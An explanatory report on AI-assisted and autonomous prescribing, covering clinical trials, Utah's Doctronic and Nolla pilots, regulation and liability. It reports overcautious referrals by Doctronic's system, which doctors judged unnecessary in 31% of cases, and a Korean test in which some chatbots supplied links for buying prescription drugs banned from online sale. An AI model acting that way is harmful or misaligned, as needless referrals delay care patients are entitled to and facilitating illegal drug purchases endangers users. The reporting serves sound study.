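If the tool prevented 13% of treatment errors and every treatment failure resulted from such an error, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group, nine times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The effect would be even smaller in practice because many patients recover whatever the clinician prescribes. The trial is therefore consistent with the earlier finding of fewer errors, but it makes a large short-term benefit unlikely.

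These figures also compare clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, whether or not they acted on its comments. Ignored advice makes any effect, good or bad, look smaller.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who examined an infant, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and made a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medicines. Njeri credits the tool and thinks the child would otherwise have gone home. The case shows how the tool can help, but a healthy child's unnecessary trip to a specialist is less likely to be reported.

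Access to a language model also made no detectable difference to correct antibiotic prescribing in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial mentioned earlier.

### Three checks at a TCM clinic chain

Wenzhi, a Chinese chain of TCM clinics, uses a system it calls the "TCM Brain" to support prescribing. *问止中医搭建AI全链条管控体系 筑牢中药用药安全屏障* (刘, 2026) reports what its managers told journalists in Shenzhen in September 2026 about their safety checks. All the information in the article comes from the company.

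The software adjusts doses for the patient's age and condition, screens out herbs that are unsafe in pregnancy or breastfeeding, and warns of incompatible herbs and risky combinations with conventional drugs. It also caps the dose and duration of toxic herbs and limits prescriptions for chronic diseases to 20 days. The clinic must boil the herbs itself for high-risk prescriptions, because some toxic herbs need careful preparation. A physician then reviews the prescription, a senior colleague gives a second opinion and a pharmacist makes the final check.

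A cap blocks toxic doses outright, which the composite score discussed earlier does not do, and the 20-day limit means patients return before they have taken a poor formula for months.

How much three reviews help depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the dangerous prescriptions, one in eight gets through. If all three read the same incomplete record, they may miss the same ones, and up to half get through. The company doesn't report how many prescriptions its reviewers changed or rejected, or how many patients were harmed. Its chief executive says the system assists physicians and doesn't replace them.

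### Utah's waiver

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI products. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, applied to renew prescriptions with its AI. The office, the state's licensing division and the company signed an agreement in October 2025, and the programme was made public on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

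The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. For 12 months, the division agrees not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a Utah resident's existing prescription. It also agrees not to pursue doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients they never dealt with. The waiver applies only while the company follows the agreed procedure, and it doesn't waive federal law or harmed patients' right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, and the company can ask for one extension of up to 12 months.

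### What the system can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations. They include many drugs for long-term conditions, such as lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. The list also includes contraceptives, vitamins, steroids and drugs that prevent blood clots. It leaves out controlled substances and injections.

A renewal goes through these steps:

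1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks the name.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a newer prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
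5. The system either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of the company's doctors, and patients can ask for a human at any point. The agreement also limits how many times patients can renew a drug before they have to see a clinician.

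### From full review to sampling

Doctors' oversight shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed to a doctor.

The first phase is decision support in the sense used here, and the other two are autonomous prescribing. The licensing division describes the third phase as "semi-autonomous", but for at least nine patients in ten, no doctor would look at the renewal.

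The state has said the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The agreement lists the measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them, which makes it easier to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The letter is dated 20 April 2026, although press reports place it in March. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

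The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. They also reminded board members that their role is advisory and that they should make such recommendations in public meetings.

Full review is a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't address the later phases, when that review ends. In June, the American College of Physicians focused its own objection on this, saying it was concerned by any proposal to let an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

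The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a July story by the Associated Press, reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the reporter whether they had asked the FDA for permission. They regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate. According to the summary of the same story in Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That leaves Utah as the only regulator actively watching the pilot, although a state waiver can't exempt a company from federal law.

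### What the refill system doesn't know

Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood tests, blood pressure or a hospital doctor's note that the patient should stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office asked whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record before renewing a prescription.

The office pointed out that many renewals already happen without one. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on their own records, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients they have never met. A strict rule would also exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

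The office admitted that this comparison isn't a complete defence. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing information also matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they declined.

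One of its arguments for the compromise is weak. The office wrote that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo names kidney function as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes laboratory checks for several other listed drugs:

- **Flecainide**, for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory values on file.
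- **Prednisone** for long-term use should require a doctor's visit at 60 days and every three months after that. The system should never renew short tapering courses of steroids.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

The apixaban rule would catch errors like the one in the earlier example, where the tool never received the 82-year-old man's recent creatinine result. Without the rule, the system could renew his 5 mg dose because his bottle and pharmacy record would both show it. The chatbot asks about recent blood tests, but a patient may not have heard about a kidney result or know that it matters.

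### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Commentators were still citing them in October, including Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*. The main figures, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them, are these:

| What the system did | Share of requests | What the doctors thought |
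|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | First reviewer agreed in 91% of cases; the first or a second reviewer agreed in 97% |
| Passed the request to a doctor | 28% | Right in 69% of cases, overcautious in 31% |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results very reasonable and quoted the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

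The 91% is a fairer measure than the 97%, because a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. If two doctors each independently endorsed 91% of the renewals, at least one would endorse 99% of them, but both would endorse only 83%.

For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of those, and the second doctor would want it too in about 22 cases. Under automatic refills, those 22 patients would get their drugs without anyone asking for that information, though their renewals wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

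If every overcautious referral counts as a request the doctor would have renewed, the system and the first doctor agreed on 85% of requests. Chance alone would produce about 61%, so kappa is about 0.6, which is moderate agreement. In most of the cases where the first doctor wanted more information, the second thought the renewal could go ahead, so part of the system's disagreement with the first doctor probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

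But the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out that the patient had fainted twice last week, the system and both doctors could approve a blood pressure drug that was causing the fainting. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, which can bias them towards agreeing with it. They were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

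Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests in response to the overcautious referrals. Those referrals make up about 9% of all requests. Unless the system gets better at distinguishing them from the referrals doctors agreed with, loosening it will also let through some of the latter.

### How many clean refills would show that it is safe?

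Agreement is a poor guide to rare harm, because a system could agree with doctors 99% of the time and still seriously injure one patient in 500. Counting serious errors is more direct. If none are found, a simple formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible. The limits given earlier for expert panels come from the same formula.

Suppose a share p of refills contains a serious error. The chance of seeing none in n refills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small,

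p ≈ 3 / n

Even after 1,000 refills without a problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to the Utah pilots, counting one refill per patient.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% |
| 600 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% |
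| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If Doctronic's first two phases pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. Serious errors at a rate of 1 in 2,000 would injure 50 patients in every 100,000 refills, but the 1,250 reviewed cases would more likely than not include no such error. In the third phase, a 5% sample would include only two or three of the 50.

The upper limit for an individual drug is much higher. An even spread of 1,250 patients over 192 drugs would give each drug six or seven patients. Even if 20 patients took apixaban and none had a problem, the upper limit for apixaban would be 14%. The absence of problems among patients who mostly took allergy tablets and blood pressure pills is very little evidence that blood thinners are safe.

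The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A doctor who reads the file on the day of the refill also can't see a bleed that happens six weeks later. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who is hospitalised may never think to tell a refill website. Checking hospital records for everyone who used the service would find far more of these outcomes.

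This doesn't mean the state must wait for 30,000 reviewed refills before moving on. Doctors make mistakes in renewals too, and patients who can't get a refill may stop taking a drug they need. The memo cites an estimate that links poor adherence to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But the pilot has no comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions, so it can't show whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than the usual process.

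### The other Utah pilots, and where things stand

Unlike Doctronic's pilot, Nolla Health's lets AI issue first prescriptions as well as refills. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults in Utah can get creams and other topical treatments for acne through an app. The app doesn't offer oral drugs or treat severe acne. The AI uses photos of the face and answers to set questions, and can only choose treatments approved in advance.

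A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. This is a company figure with the same limits as Doctronic's. The narrow scope is probably a better safeguard than the agreement rate, because a wrong acne cream rarely causes lasting harm.

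The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that the waiver is not an endorsement of the technology. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

Utah has also approved August AI, an app that will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had started by 8 October 2026.

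Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after launch. Either it had treated fewer than 250 patients, or the state had kept full review in place for longer than the agreement required. The company had said in July that it expected to move to automatic refills soon. The pilot's original 12-month term ended in late October, so any prescription renewals since then depend on an extension. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026), updated on 29 October, still described the Utah pilots as limited experiments with clinical oversight. The results to date therefore come from renewals that a doctor checked, and they can't show how automatic refills would perform.

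### Harm when a clinician reviewed the advice

The programmes with clinician review have reported little harm. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its doctors disagreed with the AI, and the highest rating was "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops keep the system from dispensing controlled substances.

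This is only mildly reassuring, because a small pilot in which doctors check everything should produce few serious incidents even if the AI is mediocre. The status page also acknowledged no robust evidence of benefit yet. The office had heard that patients liked the round-the-clock access and the choice of languages, but had left most outcome measures for the later phases.

### Harm when nobody did

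Far more people get advice about medicines from ordinary chatbots, with no clinician involved. The Korea Consumer Agency surveyed 500 adults who had used AI in the past year when buying or taking medicines or supplements. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports that 110 of them (22%) had stopped or changed a prescription drug without consulting a medical professional. Fifty-six of these people said they then suffered ill effects, such as a worsening of their illness or an abnormal reaction.

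The survey doesn't support the newspaper's headline that over half faced "serious" side effects. The largest group, about 30 people, had mild symptoms such as heartburn and indigestion. About 21 learned that their treatment had been set back, and about 16 needed further treatment or medication for a severe reaction. These add up to more than 56, so some people must have reported more than one problem. The 16 with severe reactions are 15% of those who changed their drugs and 3% of everyone surveyed.

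The 22% applies only to people who already used AI for their medicines, and it would be much lower across the whole Korean population. Respondents also judged for themselves what had caused their symptoms. Some may have stopped a drug because they were already getting worse, and others might have stopped even without asking a chatbot. The survey had no comparison group of people who changed their drugs without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the harm the AI caused. Still, 16 people with severe reactions among 110 is worrying, and a pharmacist could have prevented some of those reactions by asking one question.

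The agency also tested four chatbots. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms without checking the user's age, existing illnesses or current medicines. When asked how to buy prescription drugs that Korea bans from online sale, ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied links in all three tests, Claude in one and Gemini in none.

Major AI services tell users to consult a professional, but only 30% of the people surveyed had spoken to a doctor or pharmacist before buying a medicine. About 27% had delayed or skipped a hospital visit because they trusted the AI's answers.

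## Assisting or replacing the prescriber: laws, liability and the arguments

Under US federal law, pharmacies may dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer them, according to the bill summary in Legilist's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). States issue those licences. An AI system that prescribes on its own therefore needs either a change in the law or an official promise not to enforce it. Utah's pilots rely on such a promise. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

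### What counts as support

Software that only advises a licensed prescriber faces far fewer restrictions. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. The regulator explains how it reads that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

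1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients is a device.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

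Interaction and allergy alerts can qualify, as can a list of cholesterol-lowering drugs suited to a patient. The FDA considers software that recommends one specific treatment to fail the third criterion, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

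The FDA has chosen not to police software that offers a single recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the 2022 guidance, which expected software to offer more than one. It also describes single-recommendation software as potentially exempt, which overstates the change because the FDA could reverse its choice without any new law.

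It is unclear how this guidance applies to a tool that drafts complete prescriptions. Doctors can often choose between several suitable drugs, such as metoprolol and carvedilol in heart failure, so "only one option" is rarely true in a strict sense. But the FDA's examples also include a treatment plan with possible medications that a clinician should "review, revise, and finalize", which closely resembles a draft order.

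### Can the clinician check the advice?

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating which patients the tool is for and which inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show what is unknown about the patient, including missing values. That would have helped the 82-year-old man in the apixaban example, whose creatinine result never reached the tool.

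Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to check it. The tools that suggested hourly sepsis doses in the experiments described earlier would therefore probably count as devices.

Language models have difficulty meeting the criterion. The FDA wants clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A language model can write such an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. A link to the relevant part of a package insert, as in Liu and colleagues' outpatient study, comes closer to meeting the criterion because a pharmacist can verify it.

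Cooley points out that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The concern is sound, though, because planted errors misled doctors in newer trials. If anything, the FDA links the bias too closely to urgency, since radiologists followed wrong suggestions when reading mammograms, which is not emergency work.

The exemption also depends on what the developer intends, not on what clinicians do. A tool that displays its sources, its limits and every missing value could qualify even if the doctor closes the screen after four seconds.

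### Bills that would let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House on 7 January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it (U.S. Congress, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, sponsored the bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*, 2025). It had not left the committee by April 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

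Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the bill's existence makes Utah's legal position at least unsettled, since Congress would hardly need to permit something already legal. He also interprets the FDA's guidance to mean that Doctronic's refill system is a device. Utah and Doctronic answer that it is medical practice and so a matter for the states. When Bressman wrote, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model.

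Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Cicero Institute, a US policy organisation, has published a template for such laws, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). It would create a state Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, made up of technologists and clinicians, and several classes of licence. The board would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do or to limit market entry. On a nine-member board, four members could block a safety limit that the other five supported. The bill is meant to stop doctors from using regulation to protect their own incomes, which is a fair worry, but the voting rule could also block restrictions that have nothing to do with income.

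### China, the European Union and India

China's National Health Commission set stricter rules for online medical care in 2022. The treating doctor must issue the prescription personally, and AI may not generate prescriptions automatically. The rules are unclear about a doctor who accepts every herb in a formula suggested by AI, because that doctor has issued the prescription but hardly composed it. This may be one reason companies such as Wenzhi stress that their systems assist physicians.

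The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many AI medical devices are classed as high-risk, but these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

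In November 2026 the Pharmacy Council of India cautioned against prescribing medicines based on AI suggestions, as Farhat reports in *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions* (2026).

### When a signature is a decision

Almost all of these rules rely on a clinician who approves the prescription. A telehealth doctor who received 300 AI-drafted prescriptions in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks or other work.

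The pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study took 2.33 minutes per prescription unaided, and at that speed 300 drafts would take more than 11 hours. At their speed with a model's alerts, the drafts would take about five and a half hours, but that figure doesn't really apply here because the model was pointing out possible errors in a doctor's prescriptions. This doctor is checking the model's own drafts without any such alerts.

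If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, the doctor receives six faulty drafts a day. A doctor who catches half of them, which would be good at this speed, misses three a day. Over 250 working days, 750 patients would be given a prescription with a serious error.

For the signature to be a real decision, the doctor needs both time and the patient's record, including test results and recent hospital notes, because even a careful reading of a summary can't reveal what it leaves out. The doctor who approved 5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old could have spent ten minutes on the draft without finding the kidney problem.

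The doctor must also be free to reject drafts. Approving a draft might take one click, while rejecting it might mean opening the record, writing a new order and calling the patient. If an employer sets a target of 300 drafts a day and each rejection takes five minutes, rejecting one draft in ten would add two and a half hours to the day. The target in effect limits how many drafts the doctor can reject, even if the contract promises clinical independence.

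Finally, the person who signs has to answer for the result. Utah's agreement separates signing from accountability by shielding doctors who are only the named prescriber. That is fair to the doctor, but the patient then can't tell from the name on the label who made the decision.

A clinic can test whether doctors properly check AI-generated prescriptions before approving them by recording how long they spend on each draft and how often they open the patient's record, and by inserting a few incorrect drafts to see how many they stop. If doctors don't have enough time to review every draft, the clinic could send them fewer and let a narrow class of low-risk renewals through under written rules. Those renewals would be autonomous prescribing with an audit, which carries its own risks, but patients and regulators would at least know which prescriptions nobody had checked.

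Audits also have limits. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares a person monitoring an independent AI system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

### Who is liable when a reviewed prescription harms

Suppose the 82-year-old bleeds and sues. The table gives the arguments each side might make.

| Defendant | The patient's argument | The likely answer |
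|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | A careful doctor checks kidney function before signing for apixaban | The result wasn't on the screen, and the tool reported no kidney disease |
| Pharmacist | An order for a man of 82 called for a question about creatinine | The dose was standard, and the pharmacy had no access to laboratory results |
| Hospital | It installed the tool without connecting the laboratory system, and it set the workload | It relied on a licensed doctor to check every draft |
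| Developer | The tool treated a missing result as normal and didn't show the gap | The tool only advised, and the doctor decided |

The prescriber probably faces the greatest liability risk. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that liability rules generally assume physicians exercise independent judgement when they use AI. Developers benefit from that assumption, because a clinician's ability to review the advice independently can keep the software out of device regulation and gives the developer a defence when the advice is wrong.

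Pharmacists have noticed the same problem. In October 2026, Mark DasGupta of the UK's Pharmacists' Defence Association warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is in its infancy (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A month earlier, a UK national commission on regulating AI in healthcare had told the government that professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*).

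US courts have not settled several questions that would decide the apixaban case:

- whether a doctor who follows a widely used tool has met the standard of care
- whether a doctor who overrides correct advice has fallen below it
- whether AI software is a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect without being careless, or a service
- how to divide the blame between a tired reviewer and the employer who set the pace

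Liability may push doctors to agree with the software. It records every override, so a patient's lawyer can use the record against a doctor who rejected good advice, while a doctor who accepted bad advice can at least say that the tool recommended it.

Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. This makes claims against developers easier, but a patient still has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

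When no clinician reviews the prescription, the law is even less clear. Mesko lists four conditions for unsupervised prescribing: a defined scope, evidence from prospective clinical studies, the ability to recognise when a case needs a human, and settled liability. Utah's waiver leaves patients free to sue, but it doesn't determine who, if anyone, would be liable.

### What clinicians would hand over

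Doctors already use AI more for treatment plans than for diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. eMarketer reports that 30% of physicians who use AI create treatment plans with it and 17% use it to help with diagnoses. The most common use eMarketer lists is summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. A treatment plan can cover much more than drugs, so these figures don't show how many doctors let AI draft prescriptions.

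In the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), the number of answers varied by question, and the results on AI use in practice come from 1,342 physicians.

In a 2026 survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, 99% of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and 76% thought AI should support physicians rather than replace them. eMarketer reports that none of the respondents wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, and that 92% thought AI was most valuable for reducing administrative work.

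A question about "routine clinical decisions" covers both renewing a thyroid drug that a patient has taken for ten years and prescribing a new antibiotic for a child. Doctors who want to keep decisions like the antibiotic might gladly give up the renewal, and might even consider it administrative work. Doctors also have an interest in the answer because the question concerns their own jobs.

Mesko asked followers on LinkedIn when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 people who answered, 36% said never and 34% expected it within two to five years. This was an informal poll of people who follow a writer on medical technology, and it did not ask whether they wanted the change.

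Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that 85% of the physicians the AMA surveyed want a say in whether their practice adopts AI, and that clear liability rules are among the regulatory steps that would most increase their trust in it.

### The case for replacement in some tasks

The first practical argument for replacing the prescriber is access to care. According to a 2026 paper in the medical journal JAMA, quoted by Hodges (2026), the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Patients who wait for an appointment may run out of a drug they need, and even a short gap in taking a blood thinner or seizure drug can be dangerous.

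The shortage is real, but a refill service helps only people who already have a prescription. Someone who has never seen a doctor about high blood pressure has no prescription to renew. Pharmacists and nurses could also take on more renewals, though their time is also limited.

Stable refills are the most tempting task to automate. Even Bressman, who opposes Utah's approach, describes refills as lower risk than diagnosis or surgery, and as frequent and just burdensome enough to be "ripe for automation". A doctor who renews a prescription from an inbox without contacting the patient adds little that software couldn't. The Utah licensing board replied that every refill is a chance to reassess the patient. That argument applies only when someone does reassess the patient, and a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may do this more often than a hurried doctor.

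A bolder argument is that doctors now make the AI's decisions worse. In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and others claim that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They reason that if the AI is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who corrects it will mostly introduce errors. They expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Vinod and Neal Khosla work in businesses that could profit from this, which is a reason to check the evidence carefully but not to dismiss it.

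Some of the evidence supports them. In the trial of 92 doctors described earlier, GPT-4 alone did as well as doctors who had GPT-4. *Tool to teammate* tested two ways of combining clinicians with AI on diagnosis. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it after forming their own, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the combined scores was not statistically significant.

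But these are written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and recorded every relevant fact. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform humans with access to it on reasoning tests, but says these tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice. The clinician's main contribution may be facts that are missing from the record, and a test that supplies all the facts doesn't measure this.

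Clinicians can also improve on the tool, as the outpatient pharmacists did. Checking a prescription against a package insert is easier than making a diagnosis, and the pharmacists could see why the model had raised each alert. People seem to help when they can tell which of the tool's answers are wrong, so the JAMA essay's premise may hold for only some tasks.

High scores from expert panels are weaker support. The panels that preferred models to physicians also rated long formulas with unusual doses highly, and none of them followed any patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution because of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. In Penda's clinics, for example, the tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but treatment failures did not fall.

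### The case against

Opponents worry most about harms too rare for a pilot to detect. An error in a widely used system can also reach far more patients than one doctor's bad habit. If a model wrongly treats missing creatinine as normal, it does so for every patient with a missing result, in every clinic that uses it.

Defenders reply that nobody has measured individual doctors to that standard either, and that a company can correct a software error for everyone at once, whereas doctors have to unlearn a bad habit one by one. Both points are fair, but a company can correct an error only if somebody notices it.

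Software can partly solve the problem of missing information. It can block an apixaban renewal when there is no recent creatinine value, and it will apply that rule more reliably than a busy doctor. But such rules cover only the information that somebody thought to require. A doctor who notices that a patient is unsteady, or has stopped following the conversation, may reconsider a sedative that passes every written rule.

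Another objection is that no person is accountable for an AI's mistakes. *The Guessing Machine*, an essay about Google's diagnostic system AMIE, imagines it as the best intern in a hospital, barred from practice because nobody knows whom to blame when it is wrong. Lawmakers could solve the legal part of this problem by making the developer liable for every unsupervised prescription and requiring insurance. An injured patient might then get compensation more easily than from a doctor who blames the software.

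Accountability involves more than paying compensation, though. A doctor can explain the decision to the family, and fear of harming a particular person can make a doctor more careful. It is uncertain how much more careful, especially when the doctor has 300 drafts to sign.

The JAMA essay predicts that doctors will lose skill as they rely on AI, and counts this as a reason why AI will pull further ahead. The loss is also a reason for caution, because those doctors would have to catch the system's errors, take its referrals and treat patients when it fails. Renewing a stable prescription takes little skill, so doctors would probably lose little by handing over refills. But a doctor who never adjusts doses for failing kidneys may not notice when the software gets one wrong.

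### Testing and licensing AI as doctors are

Some researchers want regulators to treat AI prescribing systems as a new kind of practitioner. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under its device rules, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model is harder to test as a single device because it can interpret a laboratory result, choose a dose and counsel the patient.

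Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the proposal step by step:

1. The system passes national examinations for each skill it will use.
2. It works under supervision in approved hospitals, much like a doctor in residency.
3. Its licence specifies which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides locally which of those tasks to allow and can switch the system off.
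5. The system repeats updated tests every year, and a board reviews its results with patients.
6. The board investigates complaints, can order changes or suspend the licence, and publishes its decisions.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for systems with restricted licences and for riskier tasks, and developers would become liable as their systems gained independence. This would remove much of the incentive to use a hurried doctor's approval to avoid liability.

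Bressman doesn't think an ordinary medical examination is enough, because models can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or give different answers to the same case. The English medication study also found that answers varied between runs. An examination for prescribing would have to repeat each case many times, remove facts from the record, and count how often the system asked for the missing facts.

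Bressman also wants one national authority for AI. If each state wrote its own test, a company could start in the state with the easiest one. Standards for training doctors also varied widely in the nineteenth century, before the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed poor medical schools and led to common standards. States still license doctors, but they rely on shared national requirements.

Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Emanuel and Robert Wachter also endorse licensing, especially for systems that plan and act without human supervision. Emanuel is a leading advocate of autonomous AI, so his support shows that the two camps disagree more about how soon these systems could pass tests than about whether to test them.

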